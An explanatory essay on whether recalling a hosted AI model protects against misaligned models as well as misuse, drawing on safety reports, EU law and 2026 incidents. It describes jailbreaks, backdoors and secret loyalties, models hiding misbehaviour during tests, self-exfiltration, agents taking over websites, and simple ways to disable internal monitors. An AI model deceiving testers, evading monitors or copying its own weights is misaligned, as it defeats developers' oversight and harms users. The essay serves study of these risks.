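# Does the ability to recall an AI model protect only against misuse, or also against misaligned models?

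## What it means to recall an AI model

A developer recalls an AI model when it withdraws a released model from use, either temporarily or permanently. The word comes from manufacturing, where a carmaker that finds a bad brake asks owners to bring their cars back. A recall is easier for an AI company that runs the model on its own machines, because its customers only have access to the model, and the company can end that access itself. A recall covers every copy the developer can reach, which depends on where those copies are stored.

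### Weights, and who holds them

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else depends on someone who has the file.

With a hosted model, the developer, or a cloud company working with it, keeps the file of weights. A customer's request travels over a network to the machines that hold the weights, which compute an answer and send it back. Because each exchange passes through equipment under the developer's control, the developer can record it, refuse it, filter the answer, replace the file with a corrected version, or stop answering altogether. Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can give a fix to every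 user at once.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without further help from the developer, who cannot see what the copy does, make its owner install a fix, or switch it off. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the file down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues therefore conclude that released weights "cannot be recalled". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible, and its priorities include tools that trace harmful models already in circulation.

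Many commercial customers get more access to a model than a chat window gives, but less than a public download would. Some write programs that send requests to the model, or fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) while it stays on the developer's machines. In both cases the developer can still shut it off. Other customers run a copy on their own systems, which the developer cannot shut off even though the model was never released to the public. The developer could not shut off a stolen copy either. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

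### Restrictions short of a recall

Recall is the most drastic of several actions a developer can take on a hosted model. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) base their approach on incident response in cybersecurity and sort the options into five groups. They use "deployment correction" to mean any restriction that a developer places on a model after release, from a ban on one account to full shutdown. They exclude open-source models, for which they call such restrictions "largely unenforceable".

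User restrictions limit who can use a model. The developer blocks particular individuals or groups, by network address or identity check, or serves only an approved list of users. This stops known offenders, but it does much less when the developer cannot identify the end users, as is common when customers have built the model into their own products.

Frequency limits cap the number of users, prompts, applications built on the model, or automated calls to other software. They reduce the harm done per hour, which helps against harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation, but they don't stop a single dangerous answer from getting through.

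Capability restrictions limit what the model will do for all users. The developer can filter out answers that look like malware or viral genome sequences, reduce how much text the model can handle at once, withdraw fine-tuning, or keep an agent from setting itself new sub-goals. It can also try to train the model out of a dangerous skill. O'Brien and colleagues concede that one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability, so a clever enough prompt could still elicit it.

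Use restrictions limit the harm a bad output can do by changing where and how the model is used. A developer can bar the model from applications where a failure would do great damage, offer narrower versions for single purposes, or cut off the model's access to tools such as a web browser. A ban on certain applications works only if the developer knows what its customers are doing with the model.

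Shutdown stops everything that runs on the developer's machines. The developer can withdraw the model from the market, along with earlier versions if they may share the fault. It can also cut the power to part of a data centre, destroy the model and its data, or bar the model's return until an independent review approves it. Recalling a hosted model means removing it from the market entirely. Microsoft did this with its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta did it with its language model Galactica after three days because it produced false information.

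*Deployment corrections* describes an invented case in which a developer recalls a model. Company C offers a very capable model behind filters. Another company's weights leak, and people use the leaked model to devise prompts that defeat the filters faster than Company C can patch them. The outputs of Company C's model come to include a process for developing airborne rabies. The company's systems automatically eject the users they have flagged. Managers consider serving only approved customers, but attackers could hack those accounts. So they remove the model for everyone, train their detection systems against the leaked model, test the repair and restore service. To rely on a narrower measure, the company would have had to identify the attackers or keep its filters working, and it could do neither. This case involves misuse, but O'Brien and colleagues also list deception and power-seeking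 by a model among the grounds for shutdown.

### Recall in European law

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes recall from withdrawal. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, once deployers (in effect, professional users) have it. It defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. For a hosted model the two are nearly the same, because ending access both stops new supply and disables existing use. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page but cannot disable copies that users already have. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the amended *Article 3* keeps both definitions unchanged.

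Both definitions cover AI systems, such as a finished chatbot application, and not the models inside them. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Neither article defines the recall of a model, so lawyers will presumably apply the definition for systems. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers measures to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A milder deployment correction may therefore replace a recall.

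Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls recall the sharpest instrument in the Act and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it in public in connection with particular incidents.

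It is less clear whether the recall power applies to such incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also committed voluntarily to shutdown mechanisms by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports an objection from the French safety group CeSIA that the pledge lacks enforcement.

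### Misuse and misalignment

A developer may need to recall a model because of what people do with it or because of what the model does by itself. Misuse is a person's intentional use of a model to cause harm. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act on goals that neither its developer nor its user intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar distinction based on whether the user or the AI system is the adversary, because the two cases need different defences. The paper treats mistakes, in which a system does harm without knowing that it will, as a separate category. Its example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line, unaware that the line needed maintenance.

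Protecting against misalignment does not by itself protect against misuse, and may even make misuse more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants, unless something else prevents it.

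Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model, which means prompting it in a way that gets past its safeguards, and obtains working ransomware. This is misuse because the goal was the criminal's. The model also comes close to counting as misaligned, since it did what its developer had trained it not to do, and Shah and colleagues define misalignment as harm that a system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. But without the criminal the harm stops, so banning one account can be enough.

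An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, might break into a computer system that nobody told it to enter. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes a possible case from May 2026, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. If no user wanted the takeover, there is no user to ban, and misalignment is the natural description. However, an agent might also take over a website because it mistakes this for part of its assigned task. The alleged disregard of instructions makes a mistake less likely but does not rule it out, because an agent can also lose track of an instruction.

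The distinction between misuse and misalignment does not hold for a model that somebody has secretly trained to serve an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a range of such attacks. In a basic backdoor, the attacker adds poisoned text to the training data, and the finished model misbehaves when it meets a trigger phrase. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. In a sophisticated secret loyalty, the model would serve the attacker across many situations without a trigger, which Banerjee and Aarne thought was beyond the capabilities of models at the time. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) presents the first test models with a narrower loyalty of this sort.

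This case resembles misuse because a person, who need not be a user, intends the harm. It also meets the definition of misalignment, because the model acts on a goal that neither its developer nor its ordinary users intended. Misalignment is the more useful description for recall because the fault is in the weights, so every copy has it. The developer cannot fix it by closing the attacker's account, and the attacker may not have one. A backdoor that requires a password is closer to misuse, because someone has to supply the password.

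### Three kinds of misaligned model

What a recall must accomplish depends on how the misaligned model behaves. Some models misbehave openly, and Shah and colleagues explicitly count harm as misalignment even when the model doesn't try to hide it. If an agent takes over a website, the developer's machines hold records of what it did, and the website's owner complains. The developer has to notice the problem, judge it serious and switch the model off, and the model doesn't obstruct any of these steps.

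A developer can technically switch off a model that hides its misbehaviour as easily as any other, but has no reason to do so while the misbehaviour goes unnoticed. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a deceptive system might infer that it was being evaluated and behave well until it could evade the checks. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. This evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in a test a weaker guide to behaviour after release. It can also lengthen the detection delay, the time between a model's first harmful act and the developer's recognition of it, during which the developer does not use its power to recall the model.

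If a model also resists being stopped, a recall may fail even after the developer has found the problem and given the order. The model might, for instance, self-exfiltrate, meaning that it copies its own weights without permission to computers the developer does not control. A copy could then keep running after the recall, leaving the developer of a hosted model in much the same position as one who had published the weights.

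One view is that the ability to recall a hosted model is mainly a safeguard against people who misuse it. Another is that it is also a key backstop if a model already in use turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals nobody intended.

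## The argument that recall is mainly a safeguard against misuse

Someone who thinks that recall protects mainly against misuse can argue from four premises:

1. A person who means harm will not give up a copy of a model, so only central control over the model can stop that person.
2. The largest near-term harm from releases that nobody can undo is misuse.
3. Open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights. This leaves time to prepare before a dangerously misaligned model is free to download.
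4. A dangerous misaligned model does its harm inside the laboratory, before customers have it.

If all four premises are true, a developer that publishes its weights loses a lot of protection against misuse but very little against misalignment. A misaligned open model would arrive late enough for others to be ready, and a misaligned frontier model would do its damage before a recall could help. The premises come from writers who were mostly addressing other questions, such as whether to oppose open weights or when to test a model, and they probably would not all accept the conclusion.

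### Stopping a person who means harm

A company that learns its copy of a model is faulty may well delete it when asked, but an extortionist who uses a copy to write ransomware will not, and the developer cannot reach a copy on the extortionist's own computer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, calls the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible".

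The refusals trained into open models do little to prevent misuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

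Still, the word "only" in the premise is too strong. A would-be bioterrorist needs biological material as well as advice, and a hacker needs a flaw in software. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) thinks better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on buyers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs make bioweapons. He does not think it would be enough against models that substantially help with frontier weapons research.

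In software, defenders can repair the flaws first. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that the Firefox team used it to fix 271 bugs in a single release. But published fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises a test in which researchers gave GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Other barriers to misuse are therefore slow or partial, whereas a developer can close a hosted model to everyone at once.

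The premise also supports control over the weights in general, and recall is only one use of that control. Against a single criminal, banning an account may work as well with far less disruption. A recall also doesn't delete the model's weights. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, points out in a footnote to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that taking a model off its public interface ends misuse by outside customers, but thieves can still steal the weights.

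### What an irreversible release costs

Greenblatt wrote in June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt thought other companies probably had such models or soon would, and asked what would happen if somebody published the weights of one.

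Greenblatt estimated that open models at this level would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody published such models and the hosted ones had good safeguards against bioweapons work. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so it is compatible with no additional deaths in most years.

Most of the estimate comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt put the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million, and thought that open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone, the increase would have to be about 0.33%. Greenblatt doesn't set out how he gets from 30,000 to 100,000, but he stresses that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning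 that a few extreme outcomes contribute much of the average. One pandemic could be far worse than COVID-19, or one much-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have. The higher figure therefore depends on a judgement about these extreme outcomes. He calls the whole estimate quite uncertain, since it depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

A commenter on the post compared Greenblatt's figure with past deaths from epidemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023. At the 2025 population, that would be 2.36 million people a year, and Greenblatt's figure would add about 4%. The commenter did not know whether this was too high or too low. The comparison does not settle that question, but it shows that the estimate is not obviously too high.

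Greenblatt's number measures more than the value of recall, because the comparison is between published weights and hosted models with good safeguards. Most of the lives saved by hosting would presumably be saved by filters that block harmful requests, without anyone recalling a model. Recall matters when those filters fail.

Greenblatt's support for the premise carries more weight because misuse is not his main worry. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and he thought that open weights, at the level of ability he was discussing, probably reduce it. Researchers outside the AI companies can retrain an open model as they like, study its internals, and use a version that doesn't refuse requests. The public also gets a better idea of what AI can do. He concluded that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from misuse. Still, he described release as "paying a large tax in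 blood" for an uncertain gain and declined to campaign for it, though he also advised people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against it. On this view, irreversible release increases the harm from misuse but, on balance, lowers the risk from misalignment.

But this holds only up to a certain level of ability. Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful overall once models could significantly speed up AI research (he suggested algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast) or could replicate and adapt without human help. He also thought the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Open models have improved a lot since he wrote, and by December 2026 the best of them matched a closed model from that September. Anyone defending the premise therefore needs more than the 2025 estimate to show that current open models are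 still below both thresholds.

Evidence of near-term misuse has grown in computer security. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. These disclosures give the premise some support that doesn't depend on speculation about bioterrorism, although defenders find many of these flaws themselves and a disclosed flaw has not necessarily been exploited.

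### Time to prepare for a misaligned open model

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, argues that the takeover threat from open models is limited because they are about six months behind the best closed models. If the large companies learn to align their models and somebody then publishes a dangerous open one, the aligned closed models will have had six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. After that, Alexander expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers. He finds human misuse "more troubling".

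Six months is too long an estimate of open models' lag behind closed ones in general ability, but about right for hacking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before 3 December 2026 a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open model's score. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate.

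The lag in hacking ability is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In July, using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tests of particular skills, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI regards as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

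The real lag may be longer than the shortest of these estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public tests. Raschka points out that laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Most of the evidence suggests a lag of three to ten months, a range that includes Alexander's figure.

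Hacking gives some idea of what people can do with such a lag. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first limited it to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. By the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that an open-weight model was also strong at building complete attacks without human help. In the meantime, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fixing them was slower. By late May, according to Krikorian, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97. Five months was long enough to find many of the flaws, but the defenders knew exactly what kind of danger they were preparing for, and with a misaligned open model they might not.

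Alexander's argument also depends on its opening supposition. He himself says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. If the closed models are misaligned too, their six-month lead doesn't provide a trustworthy helper. It may not even provide a warning about the open models that follow. Alexander expects a superintelligent AI seeking to take over to hide its intentions until it is ready to act, so the developer of a misaligned closed model might not notice the problem.

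His view of misuse is another problem for the argument, because he doesn't think misuse calls for a ban on open weights now. He argues that governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly after a small one. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he thinks the first AI-assisted anthrax mailing would lead to a ban. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small disaster before a large one.

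But a ban cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, which is the first premise. Alexander can answer that the ban only needs to keep the far more dangerous model out of circulation, even though the one that doubled the effectiveness of attacks would remain there for good. If that is right, the loss of recall matters less for misuse than the argument assumes, so long as the first disaster is small and the law changes faster than the models improve.

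### Harm before release

The lag of open models behind the frontier doesn't help against a misaligned frontier model, because no stronger and safer model exists from which people could get a warning. The argument that recall matters little in this case too depends on the claim that such a model would do its harm before release.

METR set out the reasons for this in January 2025, when it criticised safety policies that concentrate on tests just before release. Such tests cannot catch a model that misbehaves earlier, and a developer uses a powerful model internally before selling access to it. In that time, an AI agent with goals of its own could sabotage the company's AI research, copy its own weights off the company's hardware, or gather human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen even earlier, during training. If most of the danger comes before release, a recall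 from customers comes too late.

Later evidence has made the claim more plausible. OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. That month, Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quoted Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Hobbhahn expected a smart misaligned model to cause harm as early as training or internal tests.

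The companies do monitor their agents internally. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports METR's finding that automated monitors at several of them caught many problems but had serious gaps. A METR researcher working with Anthropic found several fairly simple ways to disable the monitoring system or persuade it not to raise an alarm. The agents were not yet reliable enough to do this unaided.

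All this shows that harm can begin before release, but the harm may continue afterward, and a model that behaved well in the laboratory may still misbehave later. Customers use a released model in far more places and give it access to their files, accounts and software. A fault that appears only in unusual circumstances, such as a backdoor with a rare trigger, is therefore more likely to appear after release. Developers also watch a model most closely during tests, so a model clever enough to do harm in the laboratory might also be clever enough to wait until after release, as Alexander supposes in an account of a hidden takeover attempt.

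The same control also works inside the company. METR notes in its footnote that if a developer stops using a model internally, the risks of that use also stop. A developer that finds a misaligned agent sabotaging its research can switch the agent off on the same machines that would serve customers. METR's argument is therefore a good reason to make sure a recall covers the developer's own use of the model, but a much weaker reason to think that recall has little to do with misalignment.

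### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of a recall over feared misuse came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone's access to both models the same day. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic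 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. With these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government's stated reason was national security. Officials feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its CEO, Dario Amodei, had resisted. David Sacks, defending the administration, said that Anthropic had refused to patch the jailbreak. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard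 Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He was using the word in a political sense, since the stated fear was about jailbreaks, not the model's own goals.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It disputed that such a finding justified recalling a commercial product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out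 in statute, with clear rules and technical grounds.

Critics outside the company went further. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless. They said comparable abilities were available elsewhere and that the order had taken tools away from defenders. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained that the government had published no threshold the model had crossed, no technical finding, and no way to contest the decision. Krikorian also thought that the accounts of Sacks and Anthropic could not both be true, and that nothing public showed which was. Mozilla was not neutral, since it had benefited from early access to Mythos Preview, but the complaint about missing reasons doesn't depend on its neutrality.

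On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the cutoff.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the remedy, a new classifier. This smaller AI system watches requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, and Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards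 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also tried the tasks in the Amazon report on other models. Three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. The public evidence favours Anthropic's position that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

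The speed of the cutoff supports the argument about recall. Within hours of a letter arriving, a model with a vast number of users became unavailable to all of them, including any who meant harm. No government could have done this to a model with published weights. But the suspension also cut off harmless users, because the power to cut off everybody did not come with a way to tell users apart. And it is hard to say that it prevented much misuse. At the time of the order, Anthropic knew of no jailbreak of the model that had led to a harmful result, and anyone who wanted to do what the Amazon researchers had done could have used another model that evening.

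### How much misuse a recall stops

A simple measure makes the role of these other models explicit:

share of misuse stopped = share passing through the hosted model × share that does not move to a substitute

For a specific kind of misuse, such as criminals using AI to write attacks on company networks, the first factor is the share that runs through the model. The second is the share of that misuse that stops when the model is recalled, because the people behind it give up or have no other model to switch to. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the measure behaves.

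| Invented situation | Passes through the hosted model | Does not move to a substitute | Misuse stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rivals are as good | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Rivals exist but are awkward to use | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| No rival comes close | 40% | 90% | 36% |

The result differs ninefold across the three rows, even though the developer has the same power to recall in each. The second factor was probably close to zero for the technique in the Amazon report, but it would have been higher for the underlying model's most advanced abilities. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it appeared in June, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That is evidence against the argument in Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), at least for that month.

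People who switch to a weaker model also do less harm, which the measure doesn't count. Suppose that in the middle row, those who switch do half as much damage with their new model. Half of the 40% stops outright, which prevents 20% of the total harm. The other half continues at half strength, which prevents another 10%. The recall then prevents 30% of the harm, though it stops only 20% of the misuse.

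Both factors change with time. When GLM-5.3 appeared later in 2026, the second fell sharply for anyone who wanted to build attacks with AI. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but their finding is consistent with what SaferAI saw in the previous version. A recall therefore protects most against misuse of a new ability in the months before an open model catches up, and current estimates suggest those months are few.

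The measure can also compare a recall with a filter. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a filter blocks 90% of the misuse passing through the hosted model, and that the people it blocks move to substitutes as often as people cut off by a recall. In the middle row, the filter stops 18% of all misuse and the recall stops 20%, but the recall also takes the model away from every honest user, including the people repairing software. The recall is far more useful while no working filter exists. In Fable's case, that period lasted at most the 19 days of the suspension.

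The factor for substitutes applies only when someone wants the harm. If a hosted model causes damage that nobody asked for, nobody will look for another model to continue the damage after a recall. Its ordinary users may still move their work to a rival model that has its own faults.

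## The argument that recall is also a backstop against misaligned models

The case for recall as a backstop against misaligned models has four premises. Tests before release miss some misaligned models. Every copy of a model shares its faults, so a remedy has to reach them all. Small failures may come before large ones and give the developer time to act. A developer that withdraws a model still has the weights, so it can study the fault and try to repair it.

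### What tests before release miss

O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons to expect tests to miss dangerous faults. Testing methods are young, and a general-purpose model has far more uses than testers can try. Some faults appear only when the model interacts with other software, other models or organisations that are absent from the test setting. Some harms build up too slowly for tests to detect.

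A model can also become more dangerous after it has been tested. Developers issue small updates, and users find ways to get more out of the same weights, such as by connecting the model to tools or building it into agents that plan their own work. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a fictional Company A, which raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour. Agents built on its model used to reach the limit within minutes and stall for the rest of the hour. Now they can run continuously, and businesses adopt them widely. Journalists then discover that opposition groups are using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. A worldwide network of agents is also hunting for trade secrets about American computer chips, and nobody knows who prompted them. The company changed only a usage limit, so tests under the old limit would probably have missed these dangers.

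Other faults are so rare that testing would probably miss them, but they would still occur often once the model is widely used. As an invented example, suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million requests. If the developer tests it with 10,000 typical requests, the chance that the fault appears even once is about 1%. If customers then send 100 million requests a day, it will appear about 100 times a day.

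So developers will probably sometimes need a remedy after release. Whether a recall can be that remedy depends on why the tests missed the problem. If the fault was rare, the developer has a fair chance of seeing it once many people use the model. But if the model recognised the tests and behaved well only during them, it may also behave well whenever it expects to be monitored, and the developer may never find a reason to recall it.

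### One fault in every copy

A popular hosted model runs as many copies at once, all with the same weights. Suppose a developer finds that one copy, working as an agent, has been sabotaging a customer's software in pursuit of a goal it picked up in training. The developer can close that customer's account, but the customer did nothing wrong, and any of the copies working for everyone else might do the same in similar circumstances. One copy's sabotage is stronger evidence about the other copies than a human employee's sabotage would be about the rest of the staff.

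Shared weights also make failures more likely to happen together. Suppose a company uses 1,000 AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the agents are unrelated systems, about ten fail each day, and the rest can take over their work. If they are all copies of one model and the same event sets off the fault in all of them, none fail on most days, but all 1,000 fail about one day in a hundred. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, but on the day they all fail, the company has no working agents left, including any that it relied on to check the others.

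A developer can often respond to misuse by banning the accounts of the people responsible or filtering their requests. Misalignment, however, is present in every copy of the model, and customers who intend no harm can trigger it. A full shutdown may therefore suit misalignment better than misuse, even though most discussion of recall concerns hackers and bioterrorists.

This contrast has exceptions. A jailbreak that works on one copy of a model usually works on all of them, so banning the people who found it may not be enough. A developer can also address misalignment in every copy without shutting any of them down, because the same weights behave differently with different instructions, tools and limits. If a misaligned agent does harm only when it can browse the web, the developer can cut off browsing for all customers at once. Company A keeps its model on the market but brings back its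 old limit on prompts, exempting only approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services.

The shared fault is therefore a stronger argument for keeping the weights under central control than for shutdown itself. Shutdown is better when the developer doesn't know what triggers the fault, or when the model is capable enough to work around a narrower restriction. A developer that has just discovered an unintended goal may well not know what triggers the fault, because it has seen the model pursue that goal in only a few cases and has to guess how the model will pursue it elsewhere.

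O'Brien and colleagues compare shutting down a model with emergency stops in nuclear reactors, financial markets and lifts, but they also warn that withdrawing a model could break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. Passengers are normally safe in a stopped lift, but an emergency service that has come to depend on a model may have no equally safe way to stop using it. Falling back to an earlier version of the model may not help, because that version can have the same fault.

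### Safeguards on published weights

If every copy needs the remedy, publishing the weights makes misalignment, as well as misuse, harder to deal with. Some people who worry about an AI takeover argue that, for sufficiently advanced models, most measures against takeover can't be applied consistently once the weights are published. A developer might monitor its agents, restrict their tools and keep a shutdown procedure ready, but somebody else can run the same model with none of these. Even a business that means no harm might leave out monitoring because it costs money and slows agents down.

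On this view, losing recall matters because every other central safeguard is lost with it. The argument is about future models more than present ones, and is compatible with Greenblatt's opinion that open-weight models at the mid-2025 level of capability probably lowered the risk of takeover. But nobody knows how far away the dangerous level is, and a developer cannot take back open weights if users later find ways to make the model much more capable.

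*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that rogue AIs are a real concern but argues that they would not gain much power by spreading across the internet. It presents power grabs by AIs working inside influential institutions as a greater concern. If so, publishing weights loses less protection against takeover than the backstop argument assumes. However, many of the AIs inside governments and large companies are likely to be hosted models, which a developer can withdraw. The objection therefore weakens the case against open weights but leaves the case for recall largely intact. Governments and large companies are also the customers that would find a recall hardest to cope with.

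The post favors having open models a year or two behind the frontier, so that the world has time to evaluate and prepare for large risks. They are currently only about three to ten months behind.

### Whether small failures give warning

Recall works as a backstop only if the developer learns of the problem before the worst harm occurs. Defenders of recall can hope that a misaligned model will fail in small ways first. A model that is not very good at hiding things will be caught hiding something, and the developer can then withdraw it before it or a more capable successor does serious damage.

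Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* contains the main argument against this hope. He thinks people should spend political effort on prevention only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He believes criminal use of open models doesn't meet this condition, but takeover by a superintelligent AI does, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He compares a takeover to the attack on Pearl Harbor, but expects the AI to judge its chances better than Japan did. He adds that preparing for the threat could take years of alignment research, so even an early warning might not leave enough time.

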